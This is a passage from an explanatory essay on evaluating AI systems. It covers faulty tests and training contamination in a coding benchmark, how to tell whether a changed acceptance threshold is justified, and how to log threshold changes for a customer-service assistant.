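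Those 138 problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so OpenAI found faulty tests in about 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% counts problems with faulty tests. It isn't a false rejection rate, because a faulty test may still accept some correct programs. Auditing the problems that models fail finds overly strict tests efficiently, but it will miss tests that are too lenient. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model can pass those from memory, so a pass isn't always evidence of skill.

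OpenAI has an interest in the result because its own models failed some of these problems. But others can check the claim by running a correct program against a test and seeing whether the program fails. OpenAI also concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, which is different from recounting its own failures as passes. The research organisation Epoch AI later rated the benchmark "Flawed" too, on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

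### Correcting a threshold or lowering the bar

A team whose product has just failed has a motive to blame the test, and sometimes the test is at fault. The size or direction of a threshold change doesn't show whether the change is justified. If a new checker scores everything lower, moving the threshold from 0.75 to 0.62 may leave both error rates unchanged. If a new checker gives higher scores, keeping the threshold at 0.75 lowers the acceptance standard even though nobody has changed a setting. The record lists the standard and the threshold separately so that readers can check whether the standard has changed.

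US states face the same problem with school tests. According to the Center for Assessment's *Using Reference Data to Inform Standard-Setting* (2025), they must consider setting new cut scores when they launch a test, revise what pupils should learn, or make other changes that could affect whether results are comparable. These are all changes in the test or in what it should measure, so disappointing results alone would not qualify. A company could use the same distinction to list what should trigger a review of its threshold.

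Changing the standard itself needs a wider review. *A System of Performance Standards* (2016) describes a policy review in which a state or governing agency examines recommended cut scores for coherence, consistency, viability and consequences. The broadband company could ask whether the new limit is consistent with the limits for its other services, whether its employees can handle the questions the assistant will no longer answer, and what customers could lose from the extra errors.

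A proposal to change what counts as an error is hardest to judge when it is reasonable but comes at a convenient moment. Suppose a new version of the assistant has an error rate of 5.5% among released answers, above the limit of 4%. Its developers point out that many of the errors are rounded prices and propose counting these as supported. They may be right that "about £30" harms nobody. The team should apply the new rule to the old version's answers too. If the old version's rate falls from 2.2% to 1.6%, and the new version's from 5.5% to 3.9%, the new version is within the limit, but its error rate is still more than twice the old version's.

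The head of customer service chose the 4% limit when rounded prices counted as errors. Under the new rule, the same limit allows more serious errors, so the head has to set it again after seeing both pairs of figures. People who didn't build the new version should relabel the answers without knowing which version wrote them, so that hopes for the new version don't influence the labels. The developers should also be willing to apply their rule when it counts against them, for instance when a rounded figure makes a £29.99 fee look like £29.

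The rules for raising and lowering a threshold can differ. At a cost ratio of 8, waiting a week for approval while bad answers go out is usually worse than blocking some good ones. An employee on duty could therefore be allowed to raise the threshold or switch the assistant off immediately. The old setting would return after two weeks unless the head of customer service confirmed the change. The team would need approval, based on newly labelled answers or rescored old ones, before lowering the threshold.

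Each change also needs an entry in a log. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Standard Setting Report* (2025) opens with a log of three versions, with their dates, the names of the people who made the changes, and a short description. The entry for version 1.1 mentions a new table of values for the new cut scores and gives its page number. The entry for version 1.2 describes the change only as addressing the board's feedback, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to find out what changed.

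An entry for the help desk could be nearly as short and still explain the decision: "9 September 2026. Threshold lowered from 0.75 to 0.62 because checker 2.4 gives lower scores than 2.3. Chosen on the first 800 labelled answers, tested on the other 800. False acceptance unchanged at 10%; false rejection down from 20% to 19%. Decisions changed on 31 answers, all read by two people. Standard and cost ratio unchanged." The company should also keep earlier versions of the record, so that if a customer complains in October about an answer from August, it can find out which threshold and checker were used to accept it.
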